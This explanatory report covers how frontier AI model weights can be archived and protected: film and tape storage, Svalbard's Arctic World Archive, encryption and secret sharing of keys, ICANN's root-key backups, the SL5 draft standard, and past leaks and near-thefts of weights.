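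An erasure code can turn k pieces of data into n stored pieces, any k of which are enough to recover everything. Suppose the data are two numbers, 3 and 5. Plot them as the heights of two points, at positions 1 and 2. The straight line through them reaches 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 4. The archivist stores all four numbers. If damage destroys the 3 and the 5, the 7 and 9 still determine the line, which gives the lost numbers. Any two of the four are enough. Real codes work in the same way, but they use curves with more terms and a special arithmetic that keeps each number a fixed size.

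This holds when the reader knows which pieces are missing. If some are wrong and nobody knows which, the code can repair only half as many. Checksums help by showing which frames are bad.

A long scratch could still destroy more neighbouring values than the Reed–Solomon code can replace. Piql therefore spreads each group of values along the film, so a scratch through 100 neighbouring values damages one value in each of 100 groups. Sabliński and Trujillo report that a reader can lose entire frames and still recover the data. LTO drives also use Reed–Solomon codes automatically.

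Neither system can rebuild a lost reel or cartridge on its own, but a developer can apply the same idea across reels. It could compute two extra reels from the nine, so that any nine of the 11 restore the model. Assume that each reel has an independent 1 percent chance of being unreadable when somebody needs it:

| Arrangement | Reels | Chance of losing the model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 9 | 8.6% |
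| Two full copies | 18 | 0.09% |
| Nine reels plus two computed spares | 11 | 0.016% |

The 11 reels are about six times safer than two full copies on 18 reels, which lose data if both copies of any one reel are bad. But this advantage disappears if a fire or a war reaches the building. Two full copies can be kept on different continents, and either is enough to recover the weights. The best arrangement is probably 11 reels at each of two sites.

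Piql checks files with SHA-1, a checksum that reliably detects accidental corruption. But researchers showed in 2017 that an attacker can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 value, so a developer worried about tampering should also record a newer checksum, such as SHA-256.

### Lower precision

Quantisation reduces the precision of finished weights. A program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps on its block's scale.

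Suppose a block contains the weights 0.42, −0.17, 0.08 and −0.35. Four bits can represent the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7. Dividing the weights by a step of 0.06 and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and −6. Multiplying these by the step gives 0.42, −0.18, 0.06 and −0.36, which are close to the originals but not identical. The block now needs 16 bits for the weights, plus a few for the shared step, compared with 64 bits in 16-bit storage.

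Rounding a language model's weights to eight bits usually makes almost no measurable difference to its answers. Good four-bit methods often lower scores on hard tests by a few percentage points or less, and quality tends to fall quickly below four bits. The loss can be uneven, so a model that does nearly as well on average may be noticeably worse at rare languages or long calculations.

A one-trillion-parameter model takes 17 reels of film at 16 bits per parameter, nine at eight bits and five at four bits. The difference matters a little on film and hardly at all on tape, where every version fits on one cartridge. A developer should therefore archive the most precise version it has. It should also archive the version it served to users, if that was different, because a historian would want the answers people received. Outsiders can archive Kimi K3 only in four-bit form, because that is how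 Moonshot published it.

### The Arctic World Archive

Piql opened the Arctic World Archive in March 2017 with Store Norske, a state-owned Norwegian coal-mining company. The archive is in Mine 3, a disused coal mine near Longyearbyen, the main town on the Svalbard islands, about 1,000 km north of mainland Europe. Norway, Brazil and Mexico made the first deposits.

The film is kept in silver packets stacked in a shipping container, behind a metal door about 300 metres inside the mountain, according to the BBC (2025). The collection includes manuscripts from the Vatican Library, scans of the Taj Mahal and a digital copy of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. By March 2026 the archive had received more than 130 deposits from 35 countries, according to Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026).

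Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, surrounds the vault and keeps it below zero without electricity, so a power cut would not harm the film. But Svalbard is warming quickly. Rouyet, Angell and colleagues found that the ground five metres beneath two old structures in Longyearbyen was less than two degrees below freezing, and they expect the layer that thaws each summer to thicken up to 2070 (*Permafrost thaw threatens Svalbard’s cultural heritage and modern buildings*).

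Those shallow holes are in loose ground in the town, so they are poor evidence about a chamber deep in rock. The entrance is more likely to fail. Melting permafrost let water into the entrance of the nearby Global Seed Vault, whose owners had to make major repairs in 2018, according to CUHK's *Under Repair*. The film is higher up than the mine entrance, so water entering there should not flow towards it, and Piql seals each reel in waterproof foil. A warmer vault would shorten the film's life but probably not ruin it, since Piql's recommended limit is 21 °C.

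The Arctic World Archive and GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* both describe Svalbard as a "demilitarized zone", but the law is less strict than that term suggests. The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 recognises Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands and prohibits naval bases, fortifications and warlike use. The Norwegian Government's *Frameworks and policy instruments*, part of a white paper on Svalbard, states that these prohibitions are "not a blanket ban on all military activity". Norway may defend the islands, and NATO's mutual-defence clause covers them.

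Svalbard is NATO territory close to the sea routes of Russia's Northern Fleet. In a war with NATO, Russia might want to destroy one of the world's largest satellite ground stations, which is on a plateau near the mine. A treaty would not necessarily prevent an attack, though the mountain would shelter the film from most. The archive also lacks the immunity of Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. Norwegian law applies in the vault, so a Norwegian court could presumably order its staff to hand over a reel.

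The Arctic World Archive became an independent foundation in 2025. Under Norwegian law a foundation owns itself, so no shareholder can sell it. Its rules are meant to keep commercial interests from taking over "except under extraordinary circumstances", according to the archive's *Our Foundation*. It is also building an endowment to pay for storage after its customers have gone.

This is a better design for a long-term archive than a division of a technology company, but the separation is incomplete. Bjerkestrand set up the foundation with Katrine Loen, and Piql's *Arctic World Archive Foundation Established to Safeguard the World’s Digital Memory* names him as the foundation's chair. He was still running Piql in March 2026. Piql also makes the film and the machines that write and read it. If Piql failed, others should still be able to read the reels using the published software, but new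 deposits would probably stop.

### GitHub's deposit of 2020

The closest precedent for depositing a frontier model is GitHub's archive of public code. On 2 February 2020, GitHub copied every active public software project on its site, 21 TB in total. Piql wrote the data to 186 reels, which reached the mine on 8 July after the pandemic delayed the trip. Piql's writing machine can record 21 TB in about six days at full speed, but the work took several months. GitHub's 2022 post gives the number of reels as 188 and does not explain the increase.

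Every GitHub reel has a guide, readable without a computer, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish. In 2022 GitHub added the Tech Tree, a mostly human-readable collection of works on software, computers and the technologies behind them, with the full text of Wikipedia in the same five languages. It also installed a decorated 1,400 kg steel vault, hoping that people who no longer knew what the reels were would recognise them as important.

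Even with a guide, people would need computers to recover model weights from the reels. In the guide, which IFLScience quoted, GitHub acknowledged that decoding the reels by hand would be possible in theory but "very tedious". A 1 TB model would take up about four trillion grey dots, and a person who read one every second without sleeping would need 127,000 years.

Film would, however, suit the parts of a model that people have to understand. The architecture and the worked test questions could be stored as ordinary pages. Kimi K3's tokenizer has about 160,000 entries, which at 400 to a page would fill 400 of a reel's 65,000 frames.

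No developer has announced storing a frontier model in the Arctic World Archive. The vault holds some small AI models that the government agency Geoscience Australia built for subjects such as bushfires. Customers can deposit files without publicly disclosing their contents, so a larger model could be there.

GitHub's deposit shows how easily weights can be left out. It included every project with at least 250 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and OpenAI's GPT-2 project had far more. The project contained the code for running the model, but for the weights it had only a short program that downloaded them from another company's servers. The mine therefore almost certainly holds the code without the weights, and the download address may not exist in 50 years.

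### Commercial bunkers

Most organisations that want a protected site rent one closer to home. The American storage company Iron Mountain uses a former limestone mine about 67 metres underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Mount10 sells backup space in former army bunkers in the Swiss Alps under the name Swiss Fort Knox. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs a data centre called Pionen in an old civil-defence shelter under granite in central Stockholm.

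A rock bunker protects a server against blast, storms and fires outside. It does little against a fire that starts among the backup batteries, as one did at Daejeon, and nothing against an intruder who logs in. Tapes on a shelf in the same bunker have no network connection or batteries, and cost much less to keep.

Pionen is in a capital city and Boyers is about 80 km from Pittsburgh, so neither is as remote as Svalbard. But staff can drive to either site, take out a tape, test it and return it the same day. For a company's third copy, that convenience probably matters more than another thousand kilometres of distance.

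Memory of Mankind, a project in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria, stores records on ceramic tablets. The densest tablets hold about five million characters of microscopic text, so a 1 TB model would need around 200,000 of them. This makes the tablets suitable for the instructions but not for the weights. The project also holds one of Southampton's crystals, which stores the human genome.

### Orbit and the Moon

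The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, wants to place libraries around the solar system. Its first library, a small quartz disc holding Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, left Earth in February 2018 in the sports car that SpaceX launched towards the orbit of Mars. The foundation's first lunar library was aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed in April 2019. Another burned up in January 2024 with the Peregrine lander, which leaked fuel and never reached the Moon. A later library reached the Moon in February 2024 on the Odysseus lander, which tipped over when it landed.

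These libraries are passive discs, and nobody can read them without going there. Lonestar, a company in Florida, is trying to store data that customers can retrieve by radio. It flew a small data store with an 8 TB drive on the lander Athena and tested it on the way to the Moon. Athena landed on its side in March 2025 and ran out of power within about a day. Lonestar has also announced plans to launch a group of storage satellites beyond Earth orbit, starting in 2027.

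In late 2025 the American start-up Starcloud ran Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, on an NVIDIA chip aboard a satellite. The satellite flew so low that the company expected it to burn up in the atmosphere after about 11 months. Starcloud wanted to show that computing in orbit works, not to back up the model.

An 8 TB drive on the Moon could hold several 1 TB models, and a war on Earth would be unlikely to reach it. But radiation damages flash memory, a lunar night lasts two weeks at well below −100 °C, and no one can replace a failed part. Sending 1 TB to Earth over a steady radio link of 10 megabits a second would take about nine days. Retrieving the data would also require a large dish, electricity and a crew who knew the frequencies and commands, all of which a catastrophe might remove.

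### What remoteness costs

Backups at any distant site are hard to update, and those on film are harder because film can't be overwritten. The Arctic World Archive in Svalbard takes deposits about three times a year. Claude Opus 4 was in service for 13 months, so a current model sent to the archive might be near retirement by the time its successor arrived. This matters little for a historical record, but it means the vault can't be the only backup of a working service. GitHub planned a new snapshot every five years, but it doesn't appear to have made a second by late 2026.

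Testing can harm the copy. Film becomes brittle below 0 °C, and Piql advises keeping it out of storage for as little time as possible and letting a cold reel warm up for 24 hours in its sealed bag so that moisture does not condense on it. Annual checks would therefore wear out the sealed reels. A better method is to make a duplicate set in the same batch, keep it in an ordinary archive on the mainland, and test that set instead. Testing the duplicate would reveal bad chemicals or faulty encoding, but would not detect a flood in the mine.

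In ordinary times, staff can fetch a reel within a few days and send the data over a fibre-optic cable. After a large disaster, someone might have to cross 1,000 km of Arctic sea to reach the film. Longyearbyen has about 2,500 residents, no road to any other settlement and a power station that has run on imported diesel since 2023. If shipments stopped for long, most of the people who know the vault would have to leave. The film would probably be unharmed, but the nearest working reader might be in southern Norway.

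## Controlling access to a stored copy

Anyone with a good camera and the published software can read a reel of Piql's film. This suits a land register, but the developer of a closed model would have to encrypt the files before sending them to Svalbard or anywhere else. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers get round an organisation's main defences, and a carelessly kept archive would be such a copy.

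No leading developer has published its full procedure for sealing stored weights. The steps below apply ordinary practice for protecting valuable data to model weights.

### Sealing the files

The archivist starts with a complete package of weights, tokenizer, code, instructions and recorded test questions. A program computes a SHA-256 hash of each file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. Because an intruder could replace a hash along with the weights, the developer also digitally signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching key that lets anyone check the signature. Without the private key, an intruder cannot produce a valid signature for a changed manifest.

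A signature shows only that nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them. If someone had tampered with the weights a month before that, the developer would have signed the altered version. The developer can detect most such earlier tampering by checking the weights against a hash from the day training ended.

Next, a program generates a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt the package with AES-256, a standard cipher, in chunks of perhaps 1 MB. At 2 GB a second, 1 TB takes about eight minutes. Common versions of the cipher attach a short tag to each chunk, and the decrypting program rejects any chunk that does not match its tag. This catches tampering, but in an old archive one flipped bit can make the program reject a whole chunk. The developer should therefore add error-correcting codes after encrypting the files. Whoever reads the archive can then repair damage before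 decrypting the files. The developer should also hash and sign the encrypted files, so that the people who look after the tapes can check them every year without being able to read the model.

The key must be stored apart from the archive. It is only 32 bytes long, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so it fits on a card. Large organisations usually keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The developer can encrypt this file key with a second key, store the encrypted file key beside the archive, and keep the second key in the HSM. To change who may open the archive, the developer then has to replace only the encrypted 32-byte key. This matters when the archive is on film, which cannot be overwritten. A former employee who wrote down the original file key could still decrypt the archive.

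Opening the archive should take two people. A written rule is weak if one of them is an administrator who can bypass it, so the hardware security module (HSM) should not work until two people have each inserted their own smart card.

Finally, the system logs every access. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes the log hard to alter unnoticed. If entry 41 records that two named people opened the vault on 3 May and an insider later changes the date, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 42. An insider who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so somebody outside the team should keep a recent hash. For tapes on a shelf, numbered tamper-evident bags and a paper register serve the same purpose.

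Several of these measures appear in a specification for computing platforms that host AI, published in 2026 by the European standards body ETSI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification covers encryption, integrity checks, separate keys for each customer and tamper-resistant logs. It also covers a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model, which would help an archivist prove where a file came from. Platforms must support backup and recovery of stored data and of the settings needed to restore the system.

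Hardware-bound decryption, one of ETSI's measures, could make an archive unreadable. It lets only a particular device decrypt a file, so a thief cannot open the file elsewhere. If a fire destroys the device, the owner can't open the file either without a separate recovery key.

### The archive lasts only as long as its key

Losing the only key by accident has the same effect as cryptographic erasure. If that key has a 1 percent chance of being lost each year, the yearly risk of losing the model, even with three well-placed copies, rises from the 0.0011 percent calculated earlier to about 1 percent, roughly 900 times higher. Over 30 years, the chance of losing it is about one in four.

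Where the key is stored can also defeat the purpose of keeping copies in separate places. If a developer had kept encrypted weights in Bahrain and Ireland, with the key in a cloud service that ran only in Bahrain, the 2026 drone strikes would have left the Irish copy intact but unreadable.

Writing the key on several cards reduces the risk of losing it, but anyone with one card can then open any copy of the archive they can reach. Cutting the key in half doesn't help much, because losing either half would lose the key, and a thief with one half would have to guess only 128 bits instead of 256. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, threshold secret sharing, in 1979. Each of n people holds a share of the key, and any k of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

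### Splitting a key with a polynomial

Secret sharing resembles the erasure code described for film, in which any two points fix a straight line. In that code, two of the points were the data themselves, so anyone holding those points could read the data. In secret sharing, the secret is the height of the line at position 0, the slope is random, and nobody receives the point at position 0.

For a threshold of k, the dealer, the person or device that creates the shares, builds a polynomial with the secret s as its first term:

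f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

The numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ are random, and p is a prime larger than the secret. "Mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial with k terms.

Take a 2-of-3 arrangement with the secret 7, the random slope 5 and the prime 13, so that f(x) = 7 + 5x. The shares are:

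- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 4 after subtracting 13
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 9

Suppose the first two holders combine their shares, 12 and 4. The slope is 4 − 12 = −8, which becomes 5 after adding 13. Going back one step from position 1 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. The second and third holders could also recover it from their shares, 4 and 9. Their slope is 9 − 4 = 5, and going back two steps from position 2 gives 4 − 10 = −6, which becomes 7 after adding 13.

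From their share alone, the first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 12, 1 with a slope of 11, or any of the other 11 possibilities. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, each possible secret is as likely as it was before the holder saw the share. The scheme needs remainders because in ordinary arithmetic, with a positive slope, a holder with a share of 22 would know that the secret is below 22. Real systems use numbers of 256 bits or more, so each share is about as long as the key.

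The holders cannot tell from the arithmetic whether a share is genuine. If the second holder brought a 5 instead of a 4, the calculation would give a secret of 6, and the holders would discover the mistake only when the files failed to decrypt. With three holders present, the group could find the bad share by trying different pairs. Checking each share against a signed list of hashes would identify it directly.

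Holders retire and die, so the group needs a way to replace their shares. They can do this by adding a random polynomial whose value at position 0 is zero. Adding 3x to the example gives 7 + 8x, and the shares become 2, 10 and 5. The secret is still 7, but an old share no longer works with a new one, so combining the old 12 with the new 10 gives 1. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any two of those still open the archive.

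### When the holders cannot meet

Suppose a developer gives shares to five people, any three of whom can rebuild the key, and each is unavailable with a probability of 10 percent when needed. The archive stays shut if at least three are missing:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9 percent

The factor of 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five holders are missing. The calculation assumes that holders become unavailable independently, but a war, pandemic or long blackout can stop several of them from travelling or answering the telephone at once. Anyone opening a disaster archive will probably be doing so in those conditions, so the developer should plan for the chance that holders are missing *after* a disaster.

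| Arrangement | Shares a thief needs | Chance of failure if each holder is unavailable 10% of the time | Chance of failure if each is unavailable 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 0.05% | 19% |

When half the holders are likely to be missing, a 4-of-7 arrangement is no more reliable than a single holder. A lower threshold makes recovery more likely, but it also means a thief has to compromise fewer holders.

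Where the holders live matters as much as how many there are. If a regional disaster removes two holders in a 3-of-5 arrangement, all three of the others must be available. Even if each has only a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance of failure is 27 percent. With seven holders and the same threshold, losing two leaves five, and the chance of failure returns to 0.9 percent. A thief still needs three shares, but can rob or bribe any of seven people instead of five.

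The failure in the table's 3-of-3 row has happened in practice. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main academic society, held an online election that needed all three trustees' keys to decrypt the results, and one trustee lost his key. According to Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the association had to nullify the vote and called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It would now need only two of the three keys, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election*. Turner, writing for the technology news site Digit, reported that it would also give trustees clearer written procedures. The association could rerun its election within weeks, but a developer in the same position would have to train the model again.

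### The internet's root key

The best-documented public example of a sealed, shared backup is of a key for the internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates these names, uses the key to sign the system's top level so that computers can detect forged answers.

ICANN keeps the root key signing key (KSK) in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Management in 2020*). Staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites about every three months to use the key. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) describes two safes, one for the HSMs and a laptop and the other for the smart cards that activate the HSMs, and says a different person controls each element. Two employees must open the safe room together, according to slides on the website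 of RIPE (2020), a forum for network operators. A third employee, off site, has to grant access. ICANN films the meetings, and an outside firm audits them.

Kim Davies, who runs the team responsible for the key, described its backups in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Each site has an encrypted copy of the HSMs' contents. Seven volunteers in different places hold shares of the decryption key, and he said that any four of them are enough to decrypt a copy. ICANN cannot open the backups without the volunteers, and it had never needed to in the 11 years before his talk.

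One shareholder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. He had kept his share secret, as his role required, so neither ICANN nor his family knew where it was. His relatives worked out that it was probably in a New York bank. After months of legal work they flew there, had the safe deposit box drilled open, and found the share still in its sealed bag from 2010. Four of the remaining six holders could have opened the backups without it. But replacing all the shares required all seven holders to travel, which the pandemic prevented, so ICANN thought it better to recover the missing one.

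Davies suggested recording an emergency contact for each holder, and perhaps asking holders to leave their families a clue to the share's location. He also wanted the holders to meet every five to ten years to test their smart cards, which do not last forever. ICANN had asked each holder for a yearly statement that the share was safe, but that cannot show whether the card still works.

His most serious doubt was that ICANN keeps the backups in the same buildings as the HSMs. He could think of few disasters that would disable every HSM and leave the backups usable, so the seven shareholders guard against a narrow set of failures. He wondered whether ICANN should move the backups or build a third site, which would add protection but also give attackers another target.

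ICANN (2020) disperses the trusted roles in its ordinary key signing to reduce the risk of collusion, but the pandemic kept the volunteers who hold those roles from travelling to the ceremony. In April 2020, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, it moved the volunteers' secure items to different members of its own staff near Los Angeles and held the ceremony with seven people in the room. The volunteers followed by video. The group also prepared nine months of signatures instead of three, so that it would not have to meet again that year.

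This kept the system running, but it temporarily left the items with employees of one organisation in one metropolitan area, which the original design was meant to avoid. The arrangement also depended on working post, telephones and video links, and a larger catastrophe might interrupt them all. A developer should write its emergency rule in advance, including who may take over a share and who must agree.

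A lost root key would also be easier to replace than a model. ICANN could create a new one, though Davies notes that computers worldwide would need updated settings to trust it.

### Codebreaking over decades

A thief who copies an encrypted archive in 2026 can keep it until somebody finds a way to break the cipher. If the developer re-encrypts its own copy in 2040, the stolen copy still has the old encryption.

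Ciphers can become insecure within decades. In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which used a 56-bit key. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours by trying possible keys. The same approach would not work against AES-256. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to cut the work to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take around 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

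An unpredictable mathematical discovery could break the cipher that protects the archive. A developer can hedge by encrypting the archive twice, with unrelated ciphers and separate keys, so that a thief has to break both ciphers. The developer then has to look after two keys.

The methods that protect the file key may fail before the file encryption does. Many systems encrypt this key with a public-key method such as RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST published quantum-resistant replacements in 2024. An archive sealed today should use one of these, or avoid public-key methods and split the file key among several holders with Shamir's secret sharing. A single share is equally consistent with every possible key, so no computer could work out the key from it.

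Old signatures have the same weakness, because someone who can break the signing method can forge a signature on altered weights. Publishing the manifest's hash in newspapers, libraries and other people's archives would help, since a forger would have to change all of them. The hash function can also become insecure over time, as SHA-1 did, so the developer should publish two hashes from different families.

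Weights are small enough to split by secret sharing directly. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, a program would treat every byte as a secret and give each of three sites a 1 TB share, as large as the model and meaningless on its own. The scheme would not rely on a key that could be lost or a cipher that could be broken. The program needs 1 TB of truly random numbers, because if it stretches a short random number into a long one, security again depends on a cipher.

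The drawback is that two of the three sites must survive instead of one. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing the model is about 0.03 percent, compared with 0.0001 percent for three full copies. The first risk is about 300 times higher, but far below the 1 percent risk of keeping a single key at one site.

Secrecy also matters less as a model ages. Open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only a few months, so a stolen model would lose most of its commercial value long before its encryption became breakable. Dangerous abilities, and private information that the model memorised in training, might stay sensitive for longer. A developer could make an archive easier to open later by planning to publish one share of a 3-of-5 key after 20 years. Any two of the other four holders could then rebuild the key. No developer is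 known to have made such a plan.

### The SL5 standard

The most demanding published rules for storing weights are in a draft standard for Security Level 5, dated March 2026. The goal is for companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips with new security features.

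Under the draft, a company develops and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, systems that handle the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", each an isolated subnetwork in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly. Software and requests enter an enclave, and results leave it, through controlled interfaces. Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

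The limit on outbound data is a simple defence against theft, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The drafters have not settled on a figure. At 1 megabit a second, chosen here for illustration, copying out 1 TB would take 93 days, and a 12 TB checkpoint would take about three years. The limit also slows the company's own backup software, so larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media under guard, much as o3's weights travelled to Los Alamos.

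Backing up a finished model takes only one such trip, but backing up a training run takes many. In the hypothetical $500 million run, a company that sent a checkpoint to another site once a week could lose about $37 million of work if the first site burned down. Sending one daily would reduce the loss to about $5 million, but a courier would have to carry a valuable drive 94 times.

The draft also requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the models and their keys, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance. It calls for enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone. Custodians undergo a new background check every 13 months. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, and the company must ban wireless devices there. Walls and racks block radio signals that could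 leak information.

A second vault built to these rules would be expensive. The draft allows encrypted media to travel between enclaves, but it does not appear to settle whether a company could keep an encrypted tape in an ordinary vault for 20 years if the key were stored elsewhere. The answer largely determines whether a company could afford a distant archive.

The draft lists availability as an aim, but none of its ten families of controls is for contingency planning, the part of NIST's catalogue that contains the backup rules. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* lists 49 controls and enhancements in that part. The draft does not appear to set a number of copies, a distance between them or a schedule for testing them. Its closest provisions are about equipment, and call for companies to buy from several suppliers and keep the source code and tests for custom-built parts. An appendix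 lists an open question about spares for encryption devices that cut the connection when they fail.

The omission probably reflects the draft's narrow scope. The drafters expect the complete standard to build on existing US rules for secret government systems. Those rules include FedRAMP's strictest requirements, so they require regular backups and trial restorations, but they were not written for enclaves. A trial restoration would need a second enclave with enough free chips to run the model, and a company might be reluctant to leave so much hardware idle.

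A company could meet a lower standard much sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, also adapted from NIST's catalogue, to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND's researchers think a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. SL3 might be enough for an archive of old models, but an SL3 vault holding the newest weights would be an obvious target for a state that could not break into the main site.

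### Secure weight modules

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the model cannot run while they are encrypted because, as Anthropic explains in its paper on confidential inference, the computation needs full access to them. Anyone who restores the model therefore has to decrypt the weights on some machine, and an attacker who controls that machine can copy them.

Many current chips reduce this risk with trusted execution environments, protected areas that keep other software on the same machine from reading data in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that these areas depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights. It proposes a dedicated device called a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case.

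The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands. Its owner would load the weights into a part of memory that accepts data only once, and inputs and answers would use a separate part. Fixed circuits would connect the two parts, and a monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations. Before sending any weights, the owner could require cryptographic proof that the module was genuine and correctly set up. If somebody opened the case, the module could erase its contents.

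The module is a proposal, and nobody has announced a working one for a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that protection against state-level tampering alone will take 18 months to four years to develop. The designers would also have to fit what is effectively a full graphics chip into the case and keep the loss of speed below about 10 percent. The experts the team consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among possible AI security projects.

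Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker from asking the model many questions and training another model to imitate the answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detailed output, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

A module would also make a poor archive. Its main purpose is to prevent anyone from taking the weights out, so if the only surviving copy were inside one, engineers could use the model until the hardware failed but could never move it to a new machine. A trillion-parameter model would need about eight modules with as much memory as today's large chips, and losing one could stop all of them. Sensors that detect tampering usually need power, and some existing HSMs erase their keys when the battery runs out. Rough handling after an earthquake might also set off the sensors.

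Modules would be more useful for copies that run in places the developer does not fully trust. A developer could run a copy in a foreign data centre without giving the staff there a chance to steal the weights, which would remove one objection to an arrangement like Estonia's data embassy. The developer would still need a sealed archive elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues also point out that somebody must decide who creates, holds and replaces the modules' keys.

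RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a way to run models at SL5 without waiting for new chips. It proposes buildings divided into strictly separate zones, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. According to RAND, operators could build them now with proven technology. The design limits connections and physical access and keeps the software fixed, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response. Such a building would hold a copy already loaded on working chips, but staff who needed to repair the building after a disaster would face the same barriers as an intruder.

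## When another copy adds more danger than safety

Guards, enclaves and split keys make a stored copy harder to steal, but they never bring the risk to zero. The argument for keeping few copies has three premises:

- A thief can steal any copy, so more copies mean more risk.
- Nobody can undo a theft, because the thief can copy the files again.
- A developer that loses a model can train it again.

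If all three are true, theft does permanent harm, while a developer can recover from loss by spending money and time. The developer should then accept a somewhat higher risk of loss to get a lower risk of theft.

### RAND's advice on copies

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its main study of weight theft and advised developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of systems that control and monitor access. It placed this measure at Security Level 2, the second lowest of its five levels, and called it a prerequisite for many other controls. A security team can't secure or monitor a copy it doesn't know about. RAND also warned that one less secure copy is enough for a thief, however well the developer protects the others.

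The experts largely agreed on the measures for the lower levels but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

RAND's advice would allow three copies in three monitored vaults, but not a stray copy on a researcher's laptop. RAND left availability outside the study's scope, so it did not weigh the risk of theft against the risk of loss. At SL5, it ranks security above availability and calls for keys that nobody can recover by another route. If a developer applied this rule to its only archive and then lost the key, it would lose the model too.

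### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed theft of model weights had been publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These findings are compatible because the leaks began with copies that the developers had shared willingly.

RAND cites leaks of Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral. In early 2023, Meta gave Llama's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases support RAND's advice, since the leaks came from extra copies held by other people. They are weaker evidence about sealed backups, which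 nobody uses day to day.

Three incidents in 2026 came close to weight theft without amounting to it:

- In April, members of a private chat group used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they built simple websites with it. They used the running model, and there is no report that they took its files.
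- In July, OpenAI detected about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days that aimed to extract its models' reasoning for use in rival systems. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, according to Rediff's *OpenAI employee arrested for planting recording device at office* (2026). This technique, called distillation, copies some of a model's abilities and leaves the weights where they are.
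- In September, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI had no indication that he took any weights, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). But recordings of such meetings might help a thief by revealing where the company keeps its copies or who holds the keys.

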